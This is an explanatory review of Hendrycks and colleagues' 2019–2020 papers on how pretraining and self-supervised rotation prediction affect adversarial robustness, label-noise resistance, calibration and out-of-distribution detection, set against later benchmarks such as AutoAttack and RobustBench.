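# Hendrycks and colleagues on pretraining and self-supervision as routes to robustness

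## Doubts about pretraining in 2018, and how robustness is measured

Pretraining means training a neural network on one large dataset before training it further on the task of interest. By 2018 most work in computer vision relied on it, and work in language processing increasingly did too, chiefly because pretrained models scored higher on standard tests. Late that year three researchers at Facebook showed that a model without pretraining can match a pretrained one on a leading vision benchmark if it trains for long enough. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, responded in January 2019 with the first of three papers on qualities that ordinary test scores don't measure. He and his co-authors argued that pretraining and related methods make models more robust, meaning less affected by altered, mislabelled or unfamiliar data, and make a model's confidence a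 better guide to whether its answer is right.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and self-supervision

A neural network turns an input into an output using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training "from scratch" starts these at random values and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. A pretrained network starts with the values from an earlier training run. In vision, that run has usually used ImageNet, whose standard version holds about 1.28 million photographs, each with a label from one of 1,000 classes. Someone with a few thousand labelled pictures of birds can take an ImageNet network, replace its last layer with one that outputs bird species, and continue training on the bird pictures. This second stage is called fine-tuning. Researchers hope that what the network learned about edges, textures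 and shapes from ImageNet will help it recognise birds.

People had to label every picture in ImageNet. Self-supervision avoids that work by using a task whose answers come from the data itself. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) rotated each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the rotation, which served as the label. To tell that a photograph of a dog is upside down, a network has to find the dog and learn which way up dogs usually stand. Right-angle rotations also leave no traces of resizing or blurring in the pixels, which a network could otherwise use as a shortcut.

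The best-known example for text is BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the words or word pieces in each passage and trained the network to fill them in from the context on both sides. They trained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. To apply BERT to a task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, one adds a single output layer and fine-tunes all the parameters on labelled examples. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

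Pretraining and self-supervision overlap but are not the same. ImageNet pretraining normally uses human labels, while BERT's pretraining uses none. A self-supervised task can also be added to ordinary labelled training, without a pretraining stage.

### Training from scratch catches up

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) challenged pretraining in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. They used COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, in which a model must draw a box around each object and name it (object detection) or trace the object's outline (segmentation). Models are scored from 0 to 100 by average precision (AP), which is higher when they find more of the objects and place the boxes more accurately. The researchers took a standard detector, changed how it normalises its internal signals so that it could train from random starting values, and otherwise altered only the length of training.

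With 180,000 training steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. With 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. Kaiming He and his co-authors point out that the shorter comparison was unfair because it left out the pretrained network's earlier training, about a hundred passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

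More surprising was how far the result held up as they took data away:

| COCO training images | AP from scratch | AP with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 (all) | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

In the smaller runs, they chose training settings to suit the pretrained model and reused them for the model trained from scratch, so any bias in the ties favors pretraining. Pretraining pulled ahead when the training set shrank to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. It also did better on PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark whose pictures contain fewer objects (82.7 against 77.6). They asked whether ImageNet pretraining is necessary and answered "No—if we have enough target data (and computation)". They agreed that it saves time but denied that it automatically protects against overfitting, where a model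 fits its training examples closely and does worse on new ones.

Later work on COCO mostly supports the 2018 result for the kind of pretraining it tested. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020) reports that ImageNet pretraining helps when a fifth of COCO's labels are used but lowers accuracy when all of them are. Self-supervised pretraining has sometimes done better. In *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021), Li, Xie and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2018 paper, compared several starting points for one large detector. Starting from random values gave 50.7 AP, pretraining on ImageNet labels gave 49.3, and pretraining on filling in hidden patches of images gave 53.3. A different self-supervised method did no better than the labels. *DINOv3* (2025) describes COCO as "mostly saturated" and reaches the state of the art with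 a small detector on top of a self-supervised network whose parameters stayed fixed. The 2018 result is therefore best read as a fairly durable finding about ImageNet labels and detection, not about pretraining in general.

### The reply: accuracy can hide differences

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) directly addressed the doubts about pretraining. It was released in January and presented at the ICML conference. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) followed in June and appeared at NeurIPS. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), released in April, extended the argument to text and to Transformers, the network design behind BERT. It appeared at the ACL conference later that year.

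All three papers argue that accuracy on clean test data, drawn from the same source as the training data, is a single measurement, and that two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently on corrupted or unusual data. The January paper accepts that longer training closes the accuracy gap, but notes that when some of the training labels are wrong, a network that trains for longer ends up memorising the errors.

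This does not refute the 2018 paper, which covered different tasks. He, Girshick and Dollár tested detection, segmentation and locating body joints. Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly tested image classification, where the model gives one label to a whole picture, and mostly used small images of 32 by 32 pixels. They therefore had to show for themselves that pretraining barely changes clean accuracy in classification.

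The failures they measured matter for safety because a deployed system will receive inputs that its builders did not foresee. It should either handle such an input correctly or flag it so that a person or a cautious fallback rule can take over. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical model that does neither and gives confident wrong diagnoses that nobody reviews.

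### Accuracy under attack and under wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Measuring a model's resistance requires a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. The two 2019 papers use a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Digital images store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. That is hard to see, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 image at once.

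They use an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point inside the allowed range. For every colour value, it computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's loss, then moves the value a small step (2/255, say) in the direction that raises the loss. If a value leaves the allowed range, the attack pulls it back to the edge. It repeats these steps ten, twenty or a hundred times. Suppose the red value that was originally 120 starts at 123, and its upper limit is 128. If increasing it keeps raising the loss, the attack moves it to 125, then 127, then 129, which is out of bounds and becomes 128.

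Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. In the June 2019 paper, a normally trained network classified 94.8% of clean test images correctly, but 0.0% under a 20-step attack. The figure is always specific to the attack used, and a more thorough one may lower it.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples made afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

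$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input and y its correct label. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ, among the allowed changes S, that makes the loss L largest. In the outer part, the trainer looks for parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. PGD solves the inner part approximately. With this method they reached 46% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. That was a record then, which shows how hard the problem was.

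Label corruption changes the training labels and leaves the test data alone. At strength s, between 0 and 1, each training label is kept with probability 1 − s and otherwise replaced with a random draw from all the classes, including the right one. With ten classes and a strength of 0.6, a label is still correct 46% of the time, 40% because it was kept and 6% because it was replaced with the right class by chance. At strength 1, the labels carry no information.

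The researchers train a separate network at each of eleven strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and combine the eleven test errors. Suppose these are 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 50 and 90%. The June 2019 paper reports the plain average, which here is 23.4%. The January paper reports the area under the error curve, which gives the two end points half weight and comes to 20.9%. The difference is small, but it makes close comparisons between the two papers' figures unreliable.

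### Unfamiliar inputs and honest confidence

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or kind than the training data; otherwise it is in-distribution. Sometimes the task still applies to an OOD input, and the model should get it right. The gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy measures this OOD generalization. For example, the 2020 paper fine-tuned BERT on transcripts of telephone calls to judge how two sentences relate logically. BERT scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, a gap of 0.6 points. It scored 82.3% on letters, a gap of −0.9 points. The gap should be read alongside the accuracy itself, because a model that guesses on every input also has no gap.

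In other cases no available answer is right, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives a photograph of a horse. The goal then is OOD detection, which requires a score for how unusual an input is. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a very simple score, the maximum softmax probability. A classifier normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. If these are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the maximum softmax probability is 0.7. Their method treats this number as the model's confidence, and the lower it is, the more suspect the input.

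A classifier's confidence can be badly misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. But real digits received even higher confidence often enough that the score separated them from noise fairly well.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures that separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher anomaly score, here a lower confidence, than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If two OOD inputs have confidences of 0.5 and 0.8 and two ordinary inputs have 0.7 and 0.9, the OOD input has the lower confidence in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.8 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC for the noise and the digits was 90%.

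AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, but a working system has to pick one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, therefore also report the share of ordinary inputs flagged by mistake when the cut-off is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. The 2020 paper reports the same measure, calling it the false alarm rate at 95% recall. If catching 95 of 100 strange inputs also means flagging 300 of 1,000 ordinary ones, the rate is 30%. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses scores 95%. A detector can do even worse if the model is more confident on strange inputs than on familiar ones.

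Calibration asks whether the confidence is right as a number. When a model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(P(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c)^2\big]}$$

where C is the confidence, Ŷ the model's answer and Y the correct one. In practice one sorts the predictions by confidence, cuts them into groups of about 100, and compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each group. Say one group has 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and a second has 60% for both. The differences are 10 points and 0. Squaring them, averaging and taking the root gives about 7.1 points, where a plain average would give 5, because squaring makes large misjudgements count for more.

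Good calibration does not guarantee good detection. A classifier that gets 80% of ordinary inputs right and assigns exactly 80% confidence to every input has zero calibration error on the ordinary inputs but an AUROC of 50%.

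## Early 2019: pretraining on labelled images

In their January 2019 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For the experiments on confidence, they added Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images (64 by 64 pixels). They pretrained the networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to matching sizes and then, in most experiments, fine-tuned the whole network.

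The table gives the main results as percentages, with training from scratch before each arrow and pretraining after it.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy (higher is better) | 45.8 → 57.4 | 24.3 → 33.5 | – |
| Clean accuracy of the same networks | 87.3 → 87.1 | 59.1 → 59.2 | – |
| Average error under label corruption (lower is better) | 28.7 → 15.9 | 55.4 → 39.1 | – |
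| RMS calibration error (lower is better) | 6.4 → 2.9 | 13.3 → 3.6 | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| Mean AUROC for OOD detection (higher is better) | 91.5 → 94.5 | 69.4 → 83.1 | 71.8 → 73.9 |

The pretrained networks did better on every measure except clean accuracy, in some cases by a wide margin. It is less clear how much of each gain came from the pretraining itself, because these networks spent far less time training on the target data than the others, and that alone can affect most of these measures.

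### Adversarial pretraining

Adversarial training in 2019 suffered from severe overfitting. A large network could learn to withstand attacks on all of its CIFAR-10 training images and still fail on more than half of the test images. Other researchers had speculated that closing this gap would take much more data for the same task, but Hendrycks's team tried data from a different task.

They first trained a network adversarially on the 1,000 classes of the shrunken ImageNet. They then continued the adversarial training on CIFAR for five epochs (passes through the training set), making small changes to the parameters at each step. They trained a comparison network adversarially on CIFAR alone for 100 epochs. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the pretrained network was 11.6 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 points more accurate on CIFAR-100.

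The gain in robustness depended on the kind of attack used during pretraining. A targeted attack is designed to make the network give one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. Earlier groups had used targeted attacks on ImageNet, but the team found that pretraining against targeted attacks, or against no attack, gave no substantial robustness. This limits the result's relevance to the dispute that prompted the paper, because the Facebook researchers had questioned ordinary ImageNet pretraining, which did little for adversarial accuracy here either.

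In one of two further experiments on where the robustness came from, the team adversarially trained only the last layer of the adversarially pretrained network, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and kept the rest fixed. Adversarial accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than full adversarial training from scratch. Features learned on ImageNet therefore stayed robust on other image datasets without any adjustment.

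The other experiment tested whether pretraining helped only because ImageNet contains the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. The team removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the pretraining. Adversarial accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. They used a smaller network for this test and did not repeat it for CIFAR-100's classes.

### Stronger attacks and a stronger baseline

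Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, tested the pretrained CIFAR-10 network with a stronger attack that used 100 PGD steps and 1,000 random starting points. Accuracy fell from 57.4% to 52.9%. Most of the drop came from the extra starting points, since 100 steps from a single start had left accuracy at 57.2%. He used 1,000 test images, so the 52.9% figure could be off by about three points either way by chance.

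*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) allowed a more even comparison by combining four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and the fourth tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. For 13 of the 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave an accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure.

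The pretrained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell 2.5 points to 54.92%. The adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under the same attacks, so the pretrained network kept nearly all of its original lead. The CIFAR-100 network's accuracy fell further, from 33.5% to 28.42%. Croce and Hein did not test the matching network trained from scratch.

A better baseline weakened the claim more than the better attacks did. Croce and Hein also tested a 2020 model by Rice and colleagues, which scored 53.42% on CIFAR-10, only 1.5 points behind the pretrained network. Huang (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, credits that score to early stopping, which means ending training before the model overfits. The two models differ in other ways, so the 1.5-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But it suggests that much of the 11.6-point gain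 came from fine-tuning for only five epochs, which, like early stopping, would avoid the overfitting of a 100-epoch run.

### Extra images overtake pretraining

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues instead added unlabelled images to the adversarial training itself. Their model reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.6 points above the pretrained network, which had the same design. Both groups were trying to make up for a shortage of images, and using the extra images in the main training run seems to have worked better than using them beforehand.

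Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences tested with AutoAttack. They exclude most defences that rely on randomness, because these often make attacks harder to compute without making the model much more robust. In a 2025 list of the downloadable CIFAR-10 models, the pretrained network from 2019 ranked 58th and Carmon and colleagues' model ranked 35th.

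In April 2026 the RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It was a much larger network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The runner-up scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, so even a standard test this good can overstate a defence's robustness. On CIFAR-100 the leader scored 42.67%, with 50 million synthetic images.

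Some published results are slightly higher. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They used a Transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. Under a 40-step PGD attack, a smaller version of their model scored 56.85% when trained without generated images and 73.77% when nine in ten training images came from an image generator.

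In June 2026, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues reported 74.32% in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* for a network that adds random noise to each image and then smooths it. The figure was 73.00% under a version of AutoAttack meant for models with random components. They suspect that the smoothing hides useful gradients from some attacks, which would make part of the gain illusory.

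The premise behind adversarial pretraining, that CIFAR has too few images for adversarial training and that more would help greatly, has held up well. But the leading CIFAR models get their extra images from generative models instead of using adversarial pretraining.

Adversarial pretraining remains useful when data and computing time are limited. For *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets of subjects such as flowers, aircraft and pets. They ranked 80 combinations of network and training method by accuracy on clean images, under three types of attack, and on images with ordinary damage such as blur. When they fine-tuned for only five epochs, or trained only the last layer, adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places. With 50 epochs, the best adversarially pretrained network came ninth, and a network pretrained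 on ordinary labels came first.

Hendrycks's team had used five epochs and last-layer training, the two settings in which adversarial pretraining still performs best. However, the best total score from the longer runs was 61% higher than the best from the five-epoch runs. A difference in data complicates the comparison with adversarial pretraining, because the winning network had pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, while all five adversarially pretrained networks had used the standard one.

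Training time is another obstacle. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model*, note that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can take more than 20 hours for a small network that otherwise trains in one. For very large models, they propose leaving the pretrained network unchanged and training a separate, smaller network to process images before they reach it.

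### Wrong labels and the length of training

A network trained on corrupted labels can lower its training loss by learning the general pattern or by memorising individual pictures. In CIFAR-100 with a corruption strength of 0.6, about 203 of the 500 training pictures of apples keep the label "apple", and the other 297 are spread over 99 wrong labels, about three to each. The correct label is still by far the most common one for pictures that look like apples, so a network that learns the general pattern will learn the right answer. To fit the 297 wrong labels as well, it has to memorise individual pictures. Networks tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise later. The team showed this with a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-100, in which further training on the wrong labels eventually made the network worse on the test images.

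Pretraining reduced the average error over all corruption strengths by 45% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100, in relative terms. It also beat Forward Correction, a method designed for corrupted labels, which estimates how often each class is mislabelled as another and adjusts the loss to compensate. On CIFAR-10, Forward Correction reduced the error from 28.7% to 25.5%, while pretraining alone reduced it to 15.9%. Adding Forward Correction to pretraining lowered the error only slightly on CIFAR-10, to 15.7%, and raised it from 39.1% to 42.8% on CIFAR-100.

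Pretraining combined better with Gold Loss Correction, a method that estimates labelling errors from a small set of labels known to be right. When 5% of the labels were trusted, pretraining cut the CIFAR-10 error from 14.0% to 7.2%. Training from scratch with twice as many trusted labels gave an error of 11.5%.

The main difficulty is that the pretrained networks trained on the corrupted labels for 10 epochs and the others for 100. In the basic comparison, the pretrained networks' learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, was also a hundred times smaller. They therefore had much less opportunity to memorise anything. The team regarded this as part of the benefit, since a pretrained network needs only brief fine-tuning to do well. That is a fair point for someone choosing a method, but it does not show that pretrained features are themselves more resistant to wrong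 labels. A more informative comparison would have been with a network trained from scratch and stopped before it began to memorise.

The choice of pretraining images mattered too. With the classes related to CIFAR-10 removed from ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 error was slightly lower, at 14.5%. Pretraining on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, gave an error of 19.3%, still far below the 28.7% without pretraining. On CIFAR-100, however, Places365 reduced the error by only 5.9 points, compared with 16.3 for ImageNet. ImageNet's larger gain may be partly due to how closely its objects and animals resemble those in CIFAR-100.

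Pretraining also helped when some classes had far fewer images than others. On the most uneven version of CIFAR-10, it cut total test error from 23.7% to 8.0%, while the best specialised method reached 19.7%.

### Calibration

Pretraining at least halved the RMS calibration error on all three datasets. The largest improvement was on CIFAR-100, where the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.5 points. Pretraining on Places365 instead of ImageNet worked almost as well, giving an RMS error of 3.1% on CIFAR-10 compared with 2.9%.

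Training length is again a possible explanation. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. After 100 epochs it may be nearly certain about every training image, and some of that certainty will carry over to test images, where it makes more mistakes. The pretrained networks trained for only 10 epochs on CIFAR, or 20 on Tiny ImageNet, so they had less time to become overconfident. The team described pretraining as a form of regularisation, which is anything that limits overfitting, but did not separate the effect of the starting values from that of the shorter training.

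Temperature tuning is a much simpler remedy. It divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered the pretrained network's calibration error further, from 4.15% to 3.55%. The team described the method as computationally demanding, which seems overstated for fitting one number, although it does require setting some data aside. They did not report results for temperature tuning on a network trained from scratch, so readers cannot tell how much of the calibration gain was possible without pretraining.

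### Detecting unfamiliar images

For OOD detection the headline result is on CIFAR-100, where the mean AUROC rose by 13.7 points. The mean covers eight sets of unfamiliar images, and the gains were very uneven:

- Gaussian noise, which looks like television static: 48.8 → 96.5
- Rademacher noise, in which every value is one of two extremes: 52.3 → 98.8
- computer-generated blobs: 85.9 → 89.6
- textures: 73.5 → 79.7
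- house numbers: 74.5 → 79.6
- scenes from Places365: 74.1 → 74.6
- scenes from LSUN, another collection: 70.5 → 70.9
- CIFAR-10 images: 75.5 → 75.3

The two kinds of noise account for about 86% of the total gain. On the other six sets the average gain was about 2.6 points, with almost no change on the two collections of scenes and the CIFAR-10 images. The network trained from scratch was about as confident about pure static as about photographs, and pretraining fixed this. But a deployed system is more likely to be given a photograph of something it was never trained on than random noise, and the CIFAR-100 result shows little improvement in that case.

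The CIFAR-10 gain looks smaller, at 3 points of mean AUROC, but it is more persuasive because it came mostly from real images. The network trained from scratch already detected noise well, so it had little room to improve there. AUROC rose by 5.4 points for textures, 5.0 for LSUN scenes and 3.6 for CIFAR-100 images.

Tiny ImageNet was a stricter test in one respect, because the team removed all 200 of its classes from the pretraining data. Pretraining still improved calibration, but its gain in detecting unfamiliar images mostly disappeared. Mean AUROC rose by 2.1 points, largely because of an 18-point rise on Gaussian noise. AUROC fell by 2.2 points for Places365, 1.6 for LSUN and 1.0 for ImageNet photographs from classes outside the usual 1,000. When the two kinds of noise are left out, the pretrained network's mean AUROC was about 0.9 points lower than that of the network trained from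 scratch.

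## Mid-2019 to 2020: self-supervised training on images and text

Pretraining on ImageNet takes more than a million labelled photographs from outside the task. In June 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues looked for similar benefits without outside images by training the network on a second, self-supervised task that used the same CIFAR photographs as the first. In the experiments on attacks and damaged images, they used the same training settings with and without the second task, so the doubts about training length in the January results mostly don't apply.

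### Predicting rotation alongside the label

The second task was the rotation puzzle that Gidaris and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The network keeps its usual output for the classes and gains a small extra one for the four rotations (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees). Both outputs draw on the same internal features, so learning to predict rotations also changes what the classifier has to work with. The combined loss is

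$$L(x,y) = L_{\text{class}}(x,y) + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} L_{\text{rot}}(R_r(x), r)$$

where R_r(x) is the image x turned by r degrees. The first term is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and the second does the same for the correct rotation. If the classification loss is 0.8 and the four rotation losses average 0.4, the total is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. In adversarial training, the attacked image takes the place of x in both terms.

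The team reasoned that a network can often recognise a zebra from its stripes alone, but stripes look much the same upside down. To predict how an image has been rotated, the network has to learn something about the animal's shape, which might still be visible when noise or blur has spoiled the texture.

These are the main CIFAR-10 results, in percent:

| Measure | Without rotation task | With rotation task |
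|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| Clean accuracy of the same networks | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| Clean accuracy of the same networks | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| Average error under label corruption (lower is better) | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Mean AUROC for OOD detection | 91.4 | 96.2 |

The rotation task's gain in adversarial accuracy was about half of what adversarial pretraining had achieved in January. It shrank to 1.22 points when the team added the task to TRADES, a stronger defence that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. TRADES alone was about 6.6 points better than standard adversarial training. Most of the rotation task's benefit therefore overlapped with what a better training method could provide.

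The result on corrupted images is more convincing. The test covered nineteen kinds of damage, such as snow, blur and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Accuracy rose by more than 11 points for both Gaussian noise and frosted-glass blur, and fell slightly only for JPEG compression. As a control, the team added rotated photographs to the normal training data without training the network to predict the rotation. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 72.3% to 63.7%, so the benefit came from predicting the rotation and not from seeing rotated pictures, which did harm on its own. Neither of the January paper's two main comparisons, on attacks and on wrong labels, had a control that isolated the cause this well.

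The label-corruption experiment has the same weakness as its January counterpart. The team trained the network on rotations alone for 100 epochs, then on the combined loss for 40. Rotation labels are always correct, however many class labels are wrong, so they give the network a reliable signal. But the second stage was also short enough to limit memorisation, which may account for some of the improvement. The team noted that longer fine-tuning would remove a small loss of accuracy on clean labels but cause the network to overfit the wrong ones. The error fell by 5.6 points, compared with 12.8 for ImageNet pretraining in January. The two papers average their errors slightly differently, but not by enough to explain the gap.

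The OOD detection comparison changed both the network and the detector. The baseline detector used only the classifier's confidence, while the new one also measured how badly the network predicted the image's rotations. Much of the January improvement on CIFAR-100 had come from detecting random noise. This time, detection clearly improved on real images. AUROC rose from 87.9% to 97.4% for textures and from 91.9% to 98.9% for house numbers. CIFAR-100 photographs, which most resemble the training data, remained difficult. Their AUROC rose from 87.2% to 90.9%, but the false alarm rate at 95% recall hardly moved, from 45.9% to 44.9%.

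The NeurIPS reviewers found the results from Hendrycks and colleagues very interesting, but their main concern was that the paper lacked a theoretical justification. The area chair recommended acceptance anyway, reasoning that experiments often come before theory. The reviewers' concern was fair, because the control shows that predicting rotations matters without showing that learning about shape is the reason.

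### Learning what one class looks like

The boldest claim in the June paper was that self-supervision could beat full supervision at detecting anomalies. A network is trained on only one CIFAR-10 class, such as horses, and must then tell new horses from the other nine classes. With only one class in training, there is no classification confidence to use, so the team instead trained the network to predict how they had rotated each image and whether they had shifted it eight pixels vertically or horizontally, with 36 possible combinations. A network trained on horses predicts these changes well for horses and usually less well for ships, so poor predictions mark an image as an anomaly.

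The supervised detector was trained to separate the one class from a large collection of miscellaneous images, with the CIFAR classes removed. Its mean AUROC was 87.3%, compared with 90.1% for the self-supervised detector. The self-supervised detector did better on eight of the ten classes but was ten points behind on aeroplanes. On 30 ImageNet classes, it scored 85.7% and the supervised detector scored 56.1%.

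The supervised score of 56.1% was suspiciously low, barely better than guessing. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, using the same collections of outlier images and type of loss, and their supervised detector scored 97.5% on ImageNet and 95.8% on CIFAR-10. A standard classifier needed only 64 random outlier images to beat the self-supervised detector on ImageNet. They were unsure why the original score was so low, because the code for that experiment was not public, but suggested that its training batches may have contained unequal numbers of normal and outlier images.

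The claim to have surpassed full supervision therefore fails on both datasets. The self-supervised detector still improved on earlier methods that used no outlier images, the best of which had scored 83.3% on CIFAR-10. It also led to better detectors such as CSI, which combines predicting transformations with training that gives similar versions of an image similar internal features. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) lists CSI at 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on the ImageNet classes.

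Large-scale pretraining has since overtaken both approaches. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on 400 million captioned images, to test whether an image matched "a photo of a" followed by the class name better than "a photo of something". With no further training, CLIP scored 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.88% on the ImageNet classes. Its pretraining data may have included the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar, which would make the test easier than it looks. It also scored only 59.0% on handwritten digits, so the method does not work well on every kind of image.

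### Moving between kinds of text

In April 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether pretrained language models cope better than older ones when the text changes. They built shifts out of seven existing datasets, either by dividing a dataset according to its source or subject, or by training on one dataset and testing on a similar one:

- SST-2 and IMDb: short film reviews by critics, and long ones by ordinary viewers
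- Yelp: reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants
- Amazon: reviews of five kinds of clothing and two kinds of entertainment
- STS-B: pairs of sentences to rate for similarity, taken from two news sources, image captions and video captions
- ReCoRD: reading comprehension of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*
- MNLI: the logical relation between two sentences, from telephone calls, letters and face-to-face conversations

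They compared thirteen models. The simplest counted words. Others used word2vec or GloVe, which represent each word by a list of numbers learned from a large amount of text. These models averaged these lists or fed them to a convolutional network (ConvNet) or an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence in order and keeps a running memory. The pretrained Transformers included BERT in two sizes and RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more data.

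The most striking result was on sentence similarity, scored as the correlation with human ratings multiplied by 100. An LSTM trained on image captions scored 75.7 on other image captions and 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3, but this was its best case. When trained on headlines and tested on other news text, RoBERTa lost 15.8 points and the larger BERT model lost 24.7. Averaged over all four shifts in this dataset, though, the LSTM lost 46 points and RoBERTa only 6.

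The results on film reviews were more mixed. When models trained on SST-2 were tested on IMDb, the smaller BERT model, BERT Base, lost 4.4 points of accuracy, the same as a ConvNet using word2vec. BERT Base was more accurate on IMDb (87.5% against 81.0%), but it had also been more accurate on SST-2. Training on IMDb and testing on SST-2 gave better support for the team's claim. BERT Base and a ConvNet using GloVe were almost equally accurate on IMDb itself (91.8% and 91.0%), but BERT Base was much more accurate on SST-2 (87.6% against 80.0%).

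Some of the other gaps reflect the test data more than the models. Every model trained on *Daily Mail* articles did at least as well on CNN articles, and an older model without a pretrained Transformer gained 6.2 points. The CNN questions were probably easier. Several of the shifts were also mild. For example, reviews of Chinese and Italian restaurants use much the same praise and complaints. BERT did struggle with a larger shift, from baby clothing reviews to music reviews.

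### What made the difference

Larger versions of BERT and the related model ALBERT did not have smaller performance gaps between familiar and unfamiliar text, although larger models often did in computer vision. The evidence was mixed on whether distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, reduces robustness. When the team trained models on CNN articles and tested them on the *Daily Mail*, the distilled version of BERT lost 10.2 points and BERT Base lost 6.6. On restaurant reviews, the distilled model was at least as robust as BERT Base.

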